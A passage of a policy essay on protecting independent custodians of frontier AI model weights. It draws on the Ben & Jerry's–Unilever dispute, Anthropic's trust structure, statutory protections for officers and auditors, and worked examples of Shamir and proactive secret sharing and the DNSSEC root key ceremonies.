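The ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's is the longest test of a private promise to leave independent people in place. Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the company in Vermont in 1978 and made it known for progressive politics. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000 for $326 million, the merger agreement gave Ben & Jerry's a separate board, controlled by independent directors who chose their own successors. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) explains that these directors could override Unilever to preserve the company's "social mission" and "brand integrity", while Unilever kept control of operations and finance.

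For about two decades the two sides settled their conflicts in private. In July 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Several US states sold their Unilever securities in response, and an activist investor intervened. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth, though the value of such a large company can fall for many reasons.

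Unilever then used its control of the business to make the directors' decision ineffective, without dismissing any independent director. In 2022 it gave the Israeli licensee what it needed to keep selling Ben & Jerry's ice cream there permanently. The directors sued, and that August a federal judge in New York refused to block the deal, finding that they had not shown irreparable harm. The two sides settled in December.

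Ben & Jerry's filed a second lawsuit in November 2024, accusing Unilever of breaking the settlement by suppressing the ice cream maker's public statements, including calls for a ceasefire in Gaza. It later alleged that Unilever had removed the chief executive, David Stever, without the consultation the merger agreement required. Greenfield resigned in September 2025, saying that the company had lost its independence.

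In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice-cream business as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum had already declared Anuradha Mittal, who chaired the independent board, unfit to serve after an audit of the Ben & Jerry's foundation, and she rejected the finding. Days after the spin-off, Magnum introduced a nine-year limit on service, which removed Mittal and two other long-serving directors without anyone having to prove misconduct.

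On 21 August 2026 a federal judge dismissed major parts of the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry’s Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). Several claims about corporate control and money survived. Five days later the company announced three new members of the independent board and a plan to replace the foundation entirely. Both sides of the dispute over the new directors relied on the merger agreement from 2000. *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026) reports Cohen's complaint that the company had added the directors improperly, and a spokesperson's reply that the appointments gave Ben & Jerry's "the right governance as per the merger agreement".

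Ben & Jerry's owner introduced a nine-year term limit in the middle of a lawsuit and applied it to the directors on the other side. The limit itself is reasonable, but its timing and targets are not. The custodians' rules would forbid this, because no change may shorten a sitting custodian's term. But Ben & Jerry's directors also had a written agreement, and 21 months after they sued, they had been replaced and no court had finally decided the claims about control.

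The legal protection in this case worked for a long time before it failed. The agreement kept the directors in place for 25 years under an owner with far more money, which few office holders in this history can match. It broke down once the directors made a decision that cost the owner a great deal, and refusing to release a frontier model's weights could cost much more than a dispute at an ice cream company.

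### The argument against entrenched guardians

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard draw the opposite lesson from Ben & Jerry's. They argued on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance in May 2026 that its directors had too much protection. They use the term "self-appointed mission guardians" for people who choose their own successors and can override investors for a public purpose. Critics usually say such guardians do too little because founders, investors and employees who own stock wear them down, but Fried and Reiter think they can also do too much. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

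Investors can roughly measure the success of a profit-seeking board, and they can replace its members. A mission such as benefiting humanity has no such measure, so nobody can write a contract that rewards its guardians for achieving it. If nobody can replace the guardians either, nothing corrects one who pursues a private cause or misjudges the consequences. Fried and Reiter call the worst outcome "double trouble", in which guardians harm investors and also achieve the opposite of what they wanted. At Ben & Jerry's, the directors' attempt to end sales in Israel made those sales permanent. Fried and Reiter's other example is OpenAI in November 2023, after which safety-minded researchers left to start competing companies.

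Fried and Reiter found only three companies with a sharp conflict of this kind built in, one of which is Anthropic. The other two gave investors no way to remove the guardians, and both had a public crisis. Anthropic's designers included what Fried and Reiter call a kill switch, which lets a large majority of stockholders end the company's trust and remove the directors the trust chose. They expect this to deter the trustees from drastic action, and to let investors remove the trustees if it doesn't. They also acknowledge that guardians whom investors can dismiss are less able to protect the public.

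### Who could end Anthropic's trust

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the special Class T stock that lets the trustees elect a growing number of the company's directors. The trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's executives picked the first five, and the trustees now elect their own successors to one-year terms. The company can enforce the trust, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. This is a weak safeguard against trustees who give in to the company or its investors, because those same parties would have to enforce the trust.

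TIME reported that a supermajority of stockholders could rewrite the trust's rules without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a failsafe in case the design proved flawed. According to Israel, Amazon and Google could not use it because they held no voting shares.

The override power does not seem to come from the company's charter. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) found no override in the charter in force that October and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement. Anthropic has not published that agreement, so outsiders can't check how many votes an override takes. The same post shows how a vacancy can weaken a formal majority. The trust elected four of the seven directors, but one of its seats was empty, which left three directors on each side and gave the chief executive the deciding vote in a tie.

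Anthropic's preparations to go public changed who holds the votes. Under its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, the trust keeps its power to elect and remove a majority of the board, but a single new share carries 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters. That share belongs to a company the seven co-founders organised, and each continuing founder has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

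If that reading is right, outside investors are no longer the main people who could use the switch. The founders include the chief executive, the person a custody scheme would most need to restrain. Nothing suggests Anthropic's founders plan to use the power this way. But a custodian has to rely on the rules, because future founders or managers may have other plans.

Suppose the founders of a different company hold 50.1% of the votes, and two-thirds of all votes can end its custody scheme. The founders would need only another 16.6 percentage points, or about a third of everyone else's votes. A rule that seems to require broad agreement would let them end the scheme with about two-thirds of the other votes against them. At an 80% threshold, they would still need only about 60% of the other votes.

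### How far the objection applies to custodians

Fried and Reiter accept that AI could pose a major threat to humanity and that guardians inside AI companies might benefit society, but they doubt that companies will install strong ones voluntarily. They also think guardians at one or two companies would do little good, because competitors without guardians would take the opportunities those companies gave up. This last point is weaker for custody of model weights, because a competitor's ability to build its own dangerous model doesn't make it safe for one person to have sole control of another company's model.

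Some evidence on insulated boards is more encouraging. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) reviews research on foundation-owned businesses, which are common in Denmark. The foundations' boards usually choose their own successors and answer to no stockholders, yet most studies find that the businesses perform about as well financially as ordinary companies, often with less risk. The scarcer evidence on social benefits is also favourable. Fried and Reiter would reply that most such foundations have little conflict with investors. The goals of the foundation behind the drug maker Novo Nordisk, for example, fit well with profit. The Danish research therefore shows that insulation from stockholders need not make managers incompetent, but it provides little evidence about what happens when a foundation's mission conflicts with large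 profits.

The best reply to Fried and Reiter comes from their own main example, Ben & Jerry's. The company's directors achieved the opposite of their goal because Unilever still controlled the business and could hand it to the licensee. One could equally conclude that the directors had too little power to make their decision hold. They could also start a public fight on a subject of their choosing, whereas a custodian can only approve or refuse requests for the weights and so has much less room to overreach.

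Custodians who refuse to let a company restore its model after a fire could ruin its investors, and its researchers might then move to a competitor that has no custodians. That would be double trouble in Fried and Reiter's sense, and they are right that somebody should be able to correct custodians who behave like this. Fixed terms and a removal panel allow some correction, though the panel can't punish an honest mistake.

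Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, worries about the opposite failure, that outsiders with formal control may lack the leverage to use it because investors, partners and founders control the money, computing power and knowledge the company needs. These outsiders may also understand the risks less well than the people who built the product. Custodians would need their own technical adviser so that they don't have to rely on whatever the leader chooses to tell them.

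A company could give its investors a way to end the scheme without letting the leader end it. This should require two-thirds of the votes, excluding those of the leader, the founders and anyone whose job depends on them. The decision should take effect only after a year. Until then the custodians would remain in office and the threshold would stay at three, so a vote to end the scheme could not speed up a release they had refused. A year's delay is harmful if the custodians really are unreasonable, and investors might insist on six months. But ending the scheme immediately would be almost as useful to a leader as the power to dismiss all five custodians.

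### A rule for the charter

An eleventh rule could combine the strongest private instruments:

11. These rules are part of the company's charter. The outside appointers hold a special class of stock, which has no right to profits and no vote except on these rules. The company may not change or escape these rules by amendment, merger, conversion, transfer of the weights or any other means without the consent of that class. Anyone who receives the weights must first adopt the same rules. Any custodian, outside appointer or panel member may sue to enforce them, and the company accepts that a release in breach of them would cause harm that money cannot repair.

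The merger wording follows the *Avatex* case. "Conversion" covers a company's move from Delaware to a state with friendlier rules. The last sentence addresses the failure to show irreparable harm, which defeated Ben & Jerry's in 2022 and the inspectors general in 2025. Delaware judges often give weight to such a clause, though it doesn't bind them. An exception allowing investors to vote to end the scheme would need to be in the charter from the start.

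The rule may not survive bankruptcy, because a court may sell the company's assets free of many earlier promises, and the buyer may not want custodians. Someone also has to persuade the founders to adopt the rule while they still control the votes. They might agree in order to reassure customers or a government, or because each fears what another might do.

### Posts that the law already protects

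Legislatures have sometimes protected the holder of a particular position inside a private company. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires many organisations to have a data protection officer, who checks how they handle personal information. Article 38 bars the organisation from instructing the officer on this work and from dismissing or penalising them for doing it. An organisation that breaches these rules can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

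The EU rule bans dismissal for a bad reason but does not require a good one, so a company can say that it is reorganising. Germany closed this gap. If the law requires a company to have a data protection officer, the company can dismiss that officer only for serious cause. In 2018 the German company Leistritz dismissed its officer within months of the appointment, citing a plan to outsource the work. The German courts held that this was not serious cause, so the dismissal was void. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice allowed Germany to keep the stricter rule, provided it did not protect an officer who could no longer do the job properly. Voiding a dismissal helps a custodian far more than compensation does, because the custodian is legally treated as never having left the post.

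Under EU banking law, a bank cannot remove its head of risk management without prior approval from the part of its board that supervises management. A chief executive who wants to remove the head of risk for warning about a large loan must therefore persuade the people who oversee the chief executive. The law does not specify acceptable reasons for removal, and a compliant board can approve any reason. For a custodian, this protection would be roughly equal to requiring the directors' consent, which does little where the founders choose the directors.

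British company auditors, who check a company's accounts from outside, are the closest parallel to custodians of model weights. Under the Companies Act 2006, only the shareholders, not the directors, can dismiss an auditor before the term ends. This takes a simple majority at a meeting, and whoever proposes it must give 28 days' notice. The auditor can send the shareholders a written defence and claim compensation. Removal over a disagreement about accounting legally counts as unfair to the shareholders, who can ask a court for a remedy.

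This design suits auditors, who work for the shareholders and protect them from the directors. It suits custodians less well, because they protect people outside the company, and a majority of shareholders may be happy to see them go. A founder with 50.1% of the votes could remove a British auditor without any other shareholder's support. The parts worth copying are the ban on dismissal by management, the right to circulate a defence, and the rule that an honest professional disagreement is an improper reason for dismissal.

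The law also requires all three posts, so a company can't avoid the protection by abolishing the post. A company that created custodians voluntarily could abolish their posts unless its charter prevented it.

### Audit rules for AI companies

The new rules for AI companies deal more with what companies must disclose than with the job security of those who check them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they use outside assessors. Legislators dropped an earlier draft's requirement for independent audits from 2030, so the act has no mandatory auditor whose dismissal it could restrict.

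It does bar a company from retaliating against employees responsible for managing the most serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger. A court deciding whether to grant temporary relief must consider the chilling effect on other employees as well as the harm to the person who sued. Judge Reyes had no such instruction when she weighed the inspectors general's lost 30 days. But an outside custodian would not be an employee, and refusing to release a key is not reporting a danger.

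Six technology companies signed an accord at the White House in September 2026 that provides for an external auditor. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so a company that dismissed its auditor after an unwelcome finding might be embarrassed, but the auditor could not use the accord to get the job back.

McDonnell and Rozenshtein discuss a stronger option, which is to require AI developers to hold a federal charter. A regulator could set conditions on how each company governs itself and revoke the charter of one that behaved unsafely. The regulator could also appoint one or a few directors, so that the board included someone the founders had not chosen. The conditions could include having independent custodians with secure terms, and a leader who dismissed them would then risk the company's right to develop AI.

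The regulator would become the weak point, because after *Slaughter* a president could probably dismiss its leaders at will. A president who wanted a company's weights could then have the condition waived. Congress could make this harder by writing the custodians' protection into the statute and allowing custodians and those who appoint them to sue to enforce it, even if the regulator was unwilling to act.

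## Making replacement depend on the other custodians' key shares

Most of the protections so far depend on someone outside the dispute, such as a judge or a regulator, who may act too late. Key shares add a protection that works immediately. The inspectors general whom the White House fired in 2025 could do nothing once their departments had locked them out, but a dismissed custodian still holds a working key share, and the successor has none. If only the sitting custodians can make a share for the successor, a lab leader who dismisses someone can't fill the position without their help. Under a fixed threshold of three, the vacancy has the same effect as a custodian's refusal, however long the court case takes.

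### How three shares give one key

The usual way to split a key comes from Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979). To let any three people rebuild the key, a dealer picks a random parabola whose value at zero is the key, then gives each person its value at a different position. Three people can combine their points to find the parabola and read off the key, but two people can't, because many parabolas pass through any two points.

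The calculations are done modulo 13, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 13, so 21 becomes 8 and −6 becomes 7. A real scheme works the same way but uses a prime number dozens of digits long.

Suppose the key is 7, and the dealer picks 3 and 2 at random as the other coefficients:

f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x²

Custodian 1 receives f(1) = 12. Custodian 2 receives f(2) = 21, which becomes 8. The five shares are 12, 8, 8, 12 and 7. The fifth happens to equal the key, but its holder can't tell.

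To rebuild the key, three custodians multiply their shares by weights that depend only on their positions, then add the results. If the other two positions are j and k, the weight for position i is j/(j − i) × k/(k − i). For custodians 1, 2 and 3 the weights are 3, −3 and 1:

3 × 12 − 3 × 8 + 1 × 8 = 20, which is 7 modulo 13.

Custodians 1 and 2 can work out only that the key is 12 plus the third share, modulo 13. The third share could be anything from 0 to 12, so the key could be too. More computing power would not help them, because their two shares contain no information about the key.

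Mathematically, one person can hold several shares. Shamir suggested that a company could give its president three, so that the president could sign cheques alone. A custody scheme must not let any custodian hold enough shares to act alone. The dealer also knows the whole curve and could make a share for anyone, so either the dealer must destroy all record of the curve, or the custodians must generate the key jointly so that nobody ever sees the whole key.

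### Changing the shares but not the key

Re-sharing adds a second random curve that equals zero at position zero, so the key stays the same while the shares change. Suppose the custodians add 5x + x²:

| Custodian | Old share | Amount added | New share (modulo 13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 8 | 11 | 6 |
| 4 | 12 | 10 | 9 |
| 5 | 7 | 11 | 5 |

The first three new shares give 3 × 5 − 3 × 9 + 6 = −6, which is 7 again. But if custodian 1 uses the old share with the other two's new ones, they get 3 × 12 − 3 × 9 + 6 = 15, or 2, which is the wrong key. Every mixture of old and new shares gives a wrong key in this example. Three old shares still give 7, so re-sharing protects the key only if enough custodians destroy their old ones.

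No single person should choose the added curve. *Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) describes a method in which every holder picks a random curve that is zero at position zero and secretly sends each colleague one value from it. Each holder adds the values received to the old share and erases everything except the result. The method is meant to stop a thief who breaks into one location after another. If a secret has to last five years and the holders refresh their shares weekly, the thief has one week, rather than five years, to collect enough shares. *Efficient Dynamic-Resharing “Verifiable Secret Sharing” Against Mobile Adversary* (Alon, Galil and Yung, 1995) addresses the same threat, an attacker who may eventually control every trustee but only a limited number at any one time. A leader who bribes one custodian this year and another next year would be such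 an attacker.

A dishonest custodian could ruin the key by sending values from a curve that isn't zero at position zero. To prevent this, each custodian publishes a disguised form of their curve's coefficients, which the others use to check the values they receive. With small numbers, the custodian who proposes 5x + x² could publish 10⁵ and 10¹ modulo 53, which are 42 and 10. Custodian 2, who received the value 1, checks that 10¹ equals 42² × 10⁴ modulo 53. Both sides come to 10, so the value is correct. Anyone can recover the coefficients when the numbers are this small, but this is thought to be infeasible when they are hundreds of digits long.

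Herzberg and colleagues' scheme keeps the key secret and recoverable as long as fewer than half of the holders are corrupt in any period. With five custodians, at most two can be corrupt, which is also the limit for a threshold of three. With a threshold of four, three corrupt custodians still couldn't rebuild the key, but the two honest ones couldn't recover it without them. *Communication-Efficient Proactive Secret Sharing for Dynamic Groups with Dishonest Majorities* (Eldefrawy, Lepoint and Leroux, 2019) presents methods for groups in which most members may be dishonest.

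### Making a successor's share

Suppose a sixth person now joins, with position 6. After the re-sharing, the curve is 7 + 8x + 3x², so the newcomer's share should be 163, or 7 modulo 13. (It equals the key by coincidence again.) Nobody knows the curve, but custodians 1, 2 and 3 can calculate its value at position 6 from their own shares. The weights for that position are 6, −15 and 10:

6 × 5 − 15 × 9 + 10 × 6 = −45, which is 7 modulo 13.

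If the custodians sent the newcomer their three shares, the newcomer could rebuild the key. Herzberg and colleagues avoid this by having the custodians first add to their shares the values of random curves that are zero at the newcomer's position. Suppose these curves add up to (x − 6)(x + 1), whose values at positions 1, 2 and 3 are 3, 1 and 1 modulo 13. The custodians then send 8, 10 and 7. The newcomer calculates 6 × 8 − 15 × 10 + 10 × 7 = −32, which is 7 modulo 13, the correct share. But using the same three numbers to rebuild the key gives 3 × 8 − 3 × 10 + 7 = 1, which is wrong.

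Making a share therefore takes three holders, the same number as a release. Suppose custodians 1 and 2 agree to a release, the other three refuse, and the leader replaces custodian 3 with a friend. Three holders must make the friend's share, but only two are willing. Dismissing all three refusers would not help, because the remaining two could not make a share. The leader needs three custodians he has not replaced to cooperate, and if three would agree to a release, he would not need to dismiss anyone.

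This protection can fail because a custodian who would refuse a release might still help a newcomer whose appointment looks routine. If the leader already has two allies, one such mistake gives him the third share he needs. The custodians therefore have to know why a seat is open and who chose the successor, and the notice rule is meant to ensure that they do. They also can't protect themselves from a leader who lawfully fills every vacancy.

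### Changing the whole group

It is unsafe for a departing custodian to give the old share to the successor, though it would be simpler. Hacking Distributed's *Decentralize Your Secrets with CHURP* (2019) explains why, using an example with five holders, any three of whom can rebuild the secret. An attacker controls two members of the old group and two of the new group, but never three at once. One of the new members he controls received a share from an honest predecessor, so the attacker now has a third share and can rebuild the secret.

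The custodians would have a similar problem even without an attacker. One term ends each year, so after three years without re-sharing, three former custodians could still have working copies of their shares and could release the key together, although none of them would hold office. Re-sharing at every handover prevents this.

A secret can also be moved to an entirely new group. *CHURP* (Maram, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes a method for blockchains, where the computers that hold a secret come and go. Its code is a research prototype that its developers do not intend for real use. The method in *Pivot* (2026) can be shown with the small numbers used here. After re-sharing, the first three custodians' weighted shares are 2, 12 and 6, which add up to 20, or 7 modulo 13. Each custodian hides their number at position zero of a new random curve and gives the new members values from that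 curve. Each new member adds up the values they receive, and the totals are shares of 7, which no one has seen. The old members must also prove that they hid the right numbers, because one false number would change the key.

The new group can have a different size and threshold, so three custodians could transfer the key to a group in which one person is enough for a release. The custodians' written rules require four of them to consent to a change of threshold, but the mathematics cannot enforce this, because any group that can rebuild the key can also deal new shares of it. The technical barrier to replacing custodians can therefore never be higher than the release threshold.

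Herzberg and colleagues assume that all holders share a clock and that messages reach everyone instantly. An attacker who can delay messages might exploit these assumptions. *APSS*, by Zhou, Schneider and Van Renesse, presents a method of refreshing shares that tolerates some of these attacks. Five custodians could avoid most of the problem by meeting in a room with their own equipment.

### The keyholders of the internet's root zone

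The closest working precedent protects a key for the internet's naming system. The root zone is the list that directs computers to .com, .uk and every other top-level domain, and a digital signature lets them check that nobody has altered it. Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), an affiliate of the non-profit ICANN, operates the key that underlies this signature. It shares control with 21 outside volunteers:

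| Keyholders | What each one holds | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic officers, seven at each of two sites | A physical key to a deposit box in the operator's safe | 3 of 7 at one site, to activate the signing key |
| Recovery key share holders, seven in total | A smart card with a share of the key that encrypts the backups | 5 of 7, to rebuild that key |

The thresholds come from IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025). PTI does this work under the name IANA. The policy bars keyholders from any affiliation with PTI, ICANN or Verisign, which maintains the root zone.

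Using the key also takes people in other roles. ICANN's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) requires at least seven people to take part, including an administrator, a witness and two people who open the safes. ICANN estimates that if 5% of trusted people are dishonest, the probability of a colluding group is less than one in a million. Three or more of seven officers would be dishonest about once in 270 cases, so most of that protection comes from the four people in other roles. The estimate seems too optimistic because it treats each person's honesty as independent. At least the administrator and the witness are the operator's own staff, and an employer can put pressure on several employees at once. With the same 5% rate and the same assumption of independence, three or more of the five weight custodians would be dishonest about once in 860 cases.

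The operator chooses the keyholders. ICANN picked the first 21 from volunteers, according to IANA's *Launch TCR Selection* (2010). Under IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*, the operator may dismiss an officer who can't attend at least one key ceremony a year, and may retire one who has served for more than five years. It retires at most one officer at each regular ceremony, and officers must continue serving until the operator has inducted a successor. Under IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, departing officers also attend a final ceremony to transfer their credentials. The operator keeps a pool of vetted reserves.

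These rules allow officers to be replaced faster than one might expect. According to IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*, three of the seven officers at the eastern site were replaced in 2022, and the other four by 2025. The three who left in 2022 had all served since 2010, so there is no sign of a purge. But three officers are enough to activate the key, and an operator could probably install three friendly ones at one site in about a year.

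The officers' deposit boxes are also in the operator's building. If officers can't attend and the current signatures are about to expire, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) lets the operator film the event and drill the boxes open. If neither site is accessible, the operator can make a temporary key elsewhere and publish it. This is reasonable for the internet, which needs signatures to keep working. The officers make secret misuse difficult, but they can't block the operator's access to its own key for long.

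A weight custodian has to be able to do that, and encryption helps. A new signing key can replace an old one as soon as other computers accept it, but a new decryption key can't open files encrypted with the old one. The custodians should therefore hold actual key shares, as the recovery holders do, instead of keys to boxes that the company can drill open. *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, an alternative design for the root zone, would have split the signing key among two or more organisations so that no single operator held all of it.

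Other parts of the root zone arrangement are worth copying, including the vetted reserves, the handover ceremony and the yearly check that recovery holders still have their cards. Weight custodians could go further and use the published disguised values to prove each year that their shares are correct without revealing the shares.

### When sitting custodians refuse a successor

Sitting custodians who can block the leader's friends can also block an honest successor. With one seat empty, making a share for a newcomer takes three of the remaining four custodians, so any two can prevent it. If they blocked every newcomer and departing custodians destroyed their shares, only two holders might be left two years after the first vacancy, and the weights would be permanently inaccessible. Shamir recognised that vetoes can paralyse a group, but his remedy of choosing a suitable threshold doesn't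 help once custodians have begun to leave.

Fried and Reiter's objection to guardians who choose their own successors also applies here. Custodians should therefore have a duty to admit anyone the outside appointers have properly chosen and to refuse everyone else.

Nobody can force a custodian to take part in a calculation, but the removal panel can give a lawful successor the predecessor's sealed backup. After a re-sharing the old backups don't fit with the new shares, so the custodians must supply new ones at the same time. A twelfth rule could combine these duties:

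12. Only sitting custodians may make a key share. Once the notice period has ended, they must re-share the key within 14 days to include a successor whom the outside appointers have chosen for a lawfully vacant seat. They may not make a share for anyone else. Each custodian then destroys the old share, and each depositary replaces the sealed backup, before a witness whom the removal panel appoints. If too few custodians cooperate, the panel may give the successor the sealed backup for that seat.

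Three custodians could try to defeat this rule by re-sharing only among themselves. The excluded custodians' old shares would not work with the new ones, but any three shares from the earlier round would still rebuild the key. The depositaries should therefore keep the old backups until the witness confirms that every lawful holder has a working new share. If the three refuse to cooperate, the panel could issue new shares using the excluded custodians' old shares and enough backups to make three. This would prevent a lockout, but no arrangement with a three-share threshold can stop three custodians from using their shares to release the weights.

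### Old shares, other copies and control of the equipment

A witness can watch a custodian destroy a smart card but can't rule out a hidden copy. One hidden copy does little harm, because rebuilding the key takes three shares from the same round of sharing. Once every copy of three of the five old shares is gone, including the sealed backups, the other two can't be used to rebuild the key. Custodians who suspect that more copies exist can re-encrypt the weights with a new key, but this helps only if the company also destroys the files encrypted with the old key.

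The custodians should change the key after every release too. In Shamir's design, the machine that combines the shares destroys its temporary copy of the key afterwards. But a company that controls that machine could record the key during a legitimate release and never need the custodians again for those files. Re-sharing would not help, since it leaves the key unchanged. Software that the company supplies for making new shares could also secretly copy them. The custodians therefore need equipment that the company doesn't control, and their own experts to inspect it.

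None of this protects the weights if the company keeps another usable copy, such as an unencrypted backup from before the scheme began. The custodians can check their own shares with arithmetic, but they need inspectors with access to the company's data centres to look for other copies, and the inspectors could still miss one.
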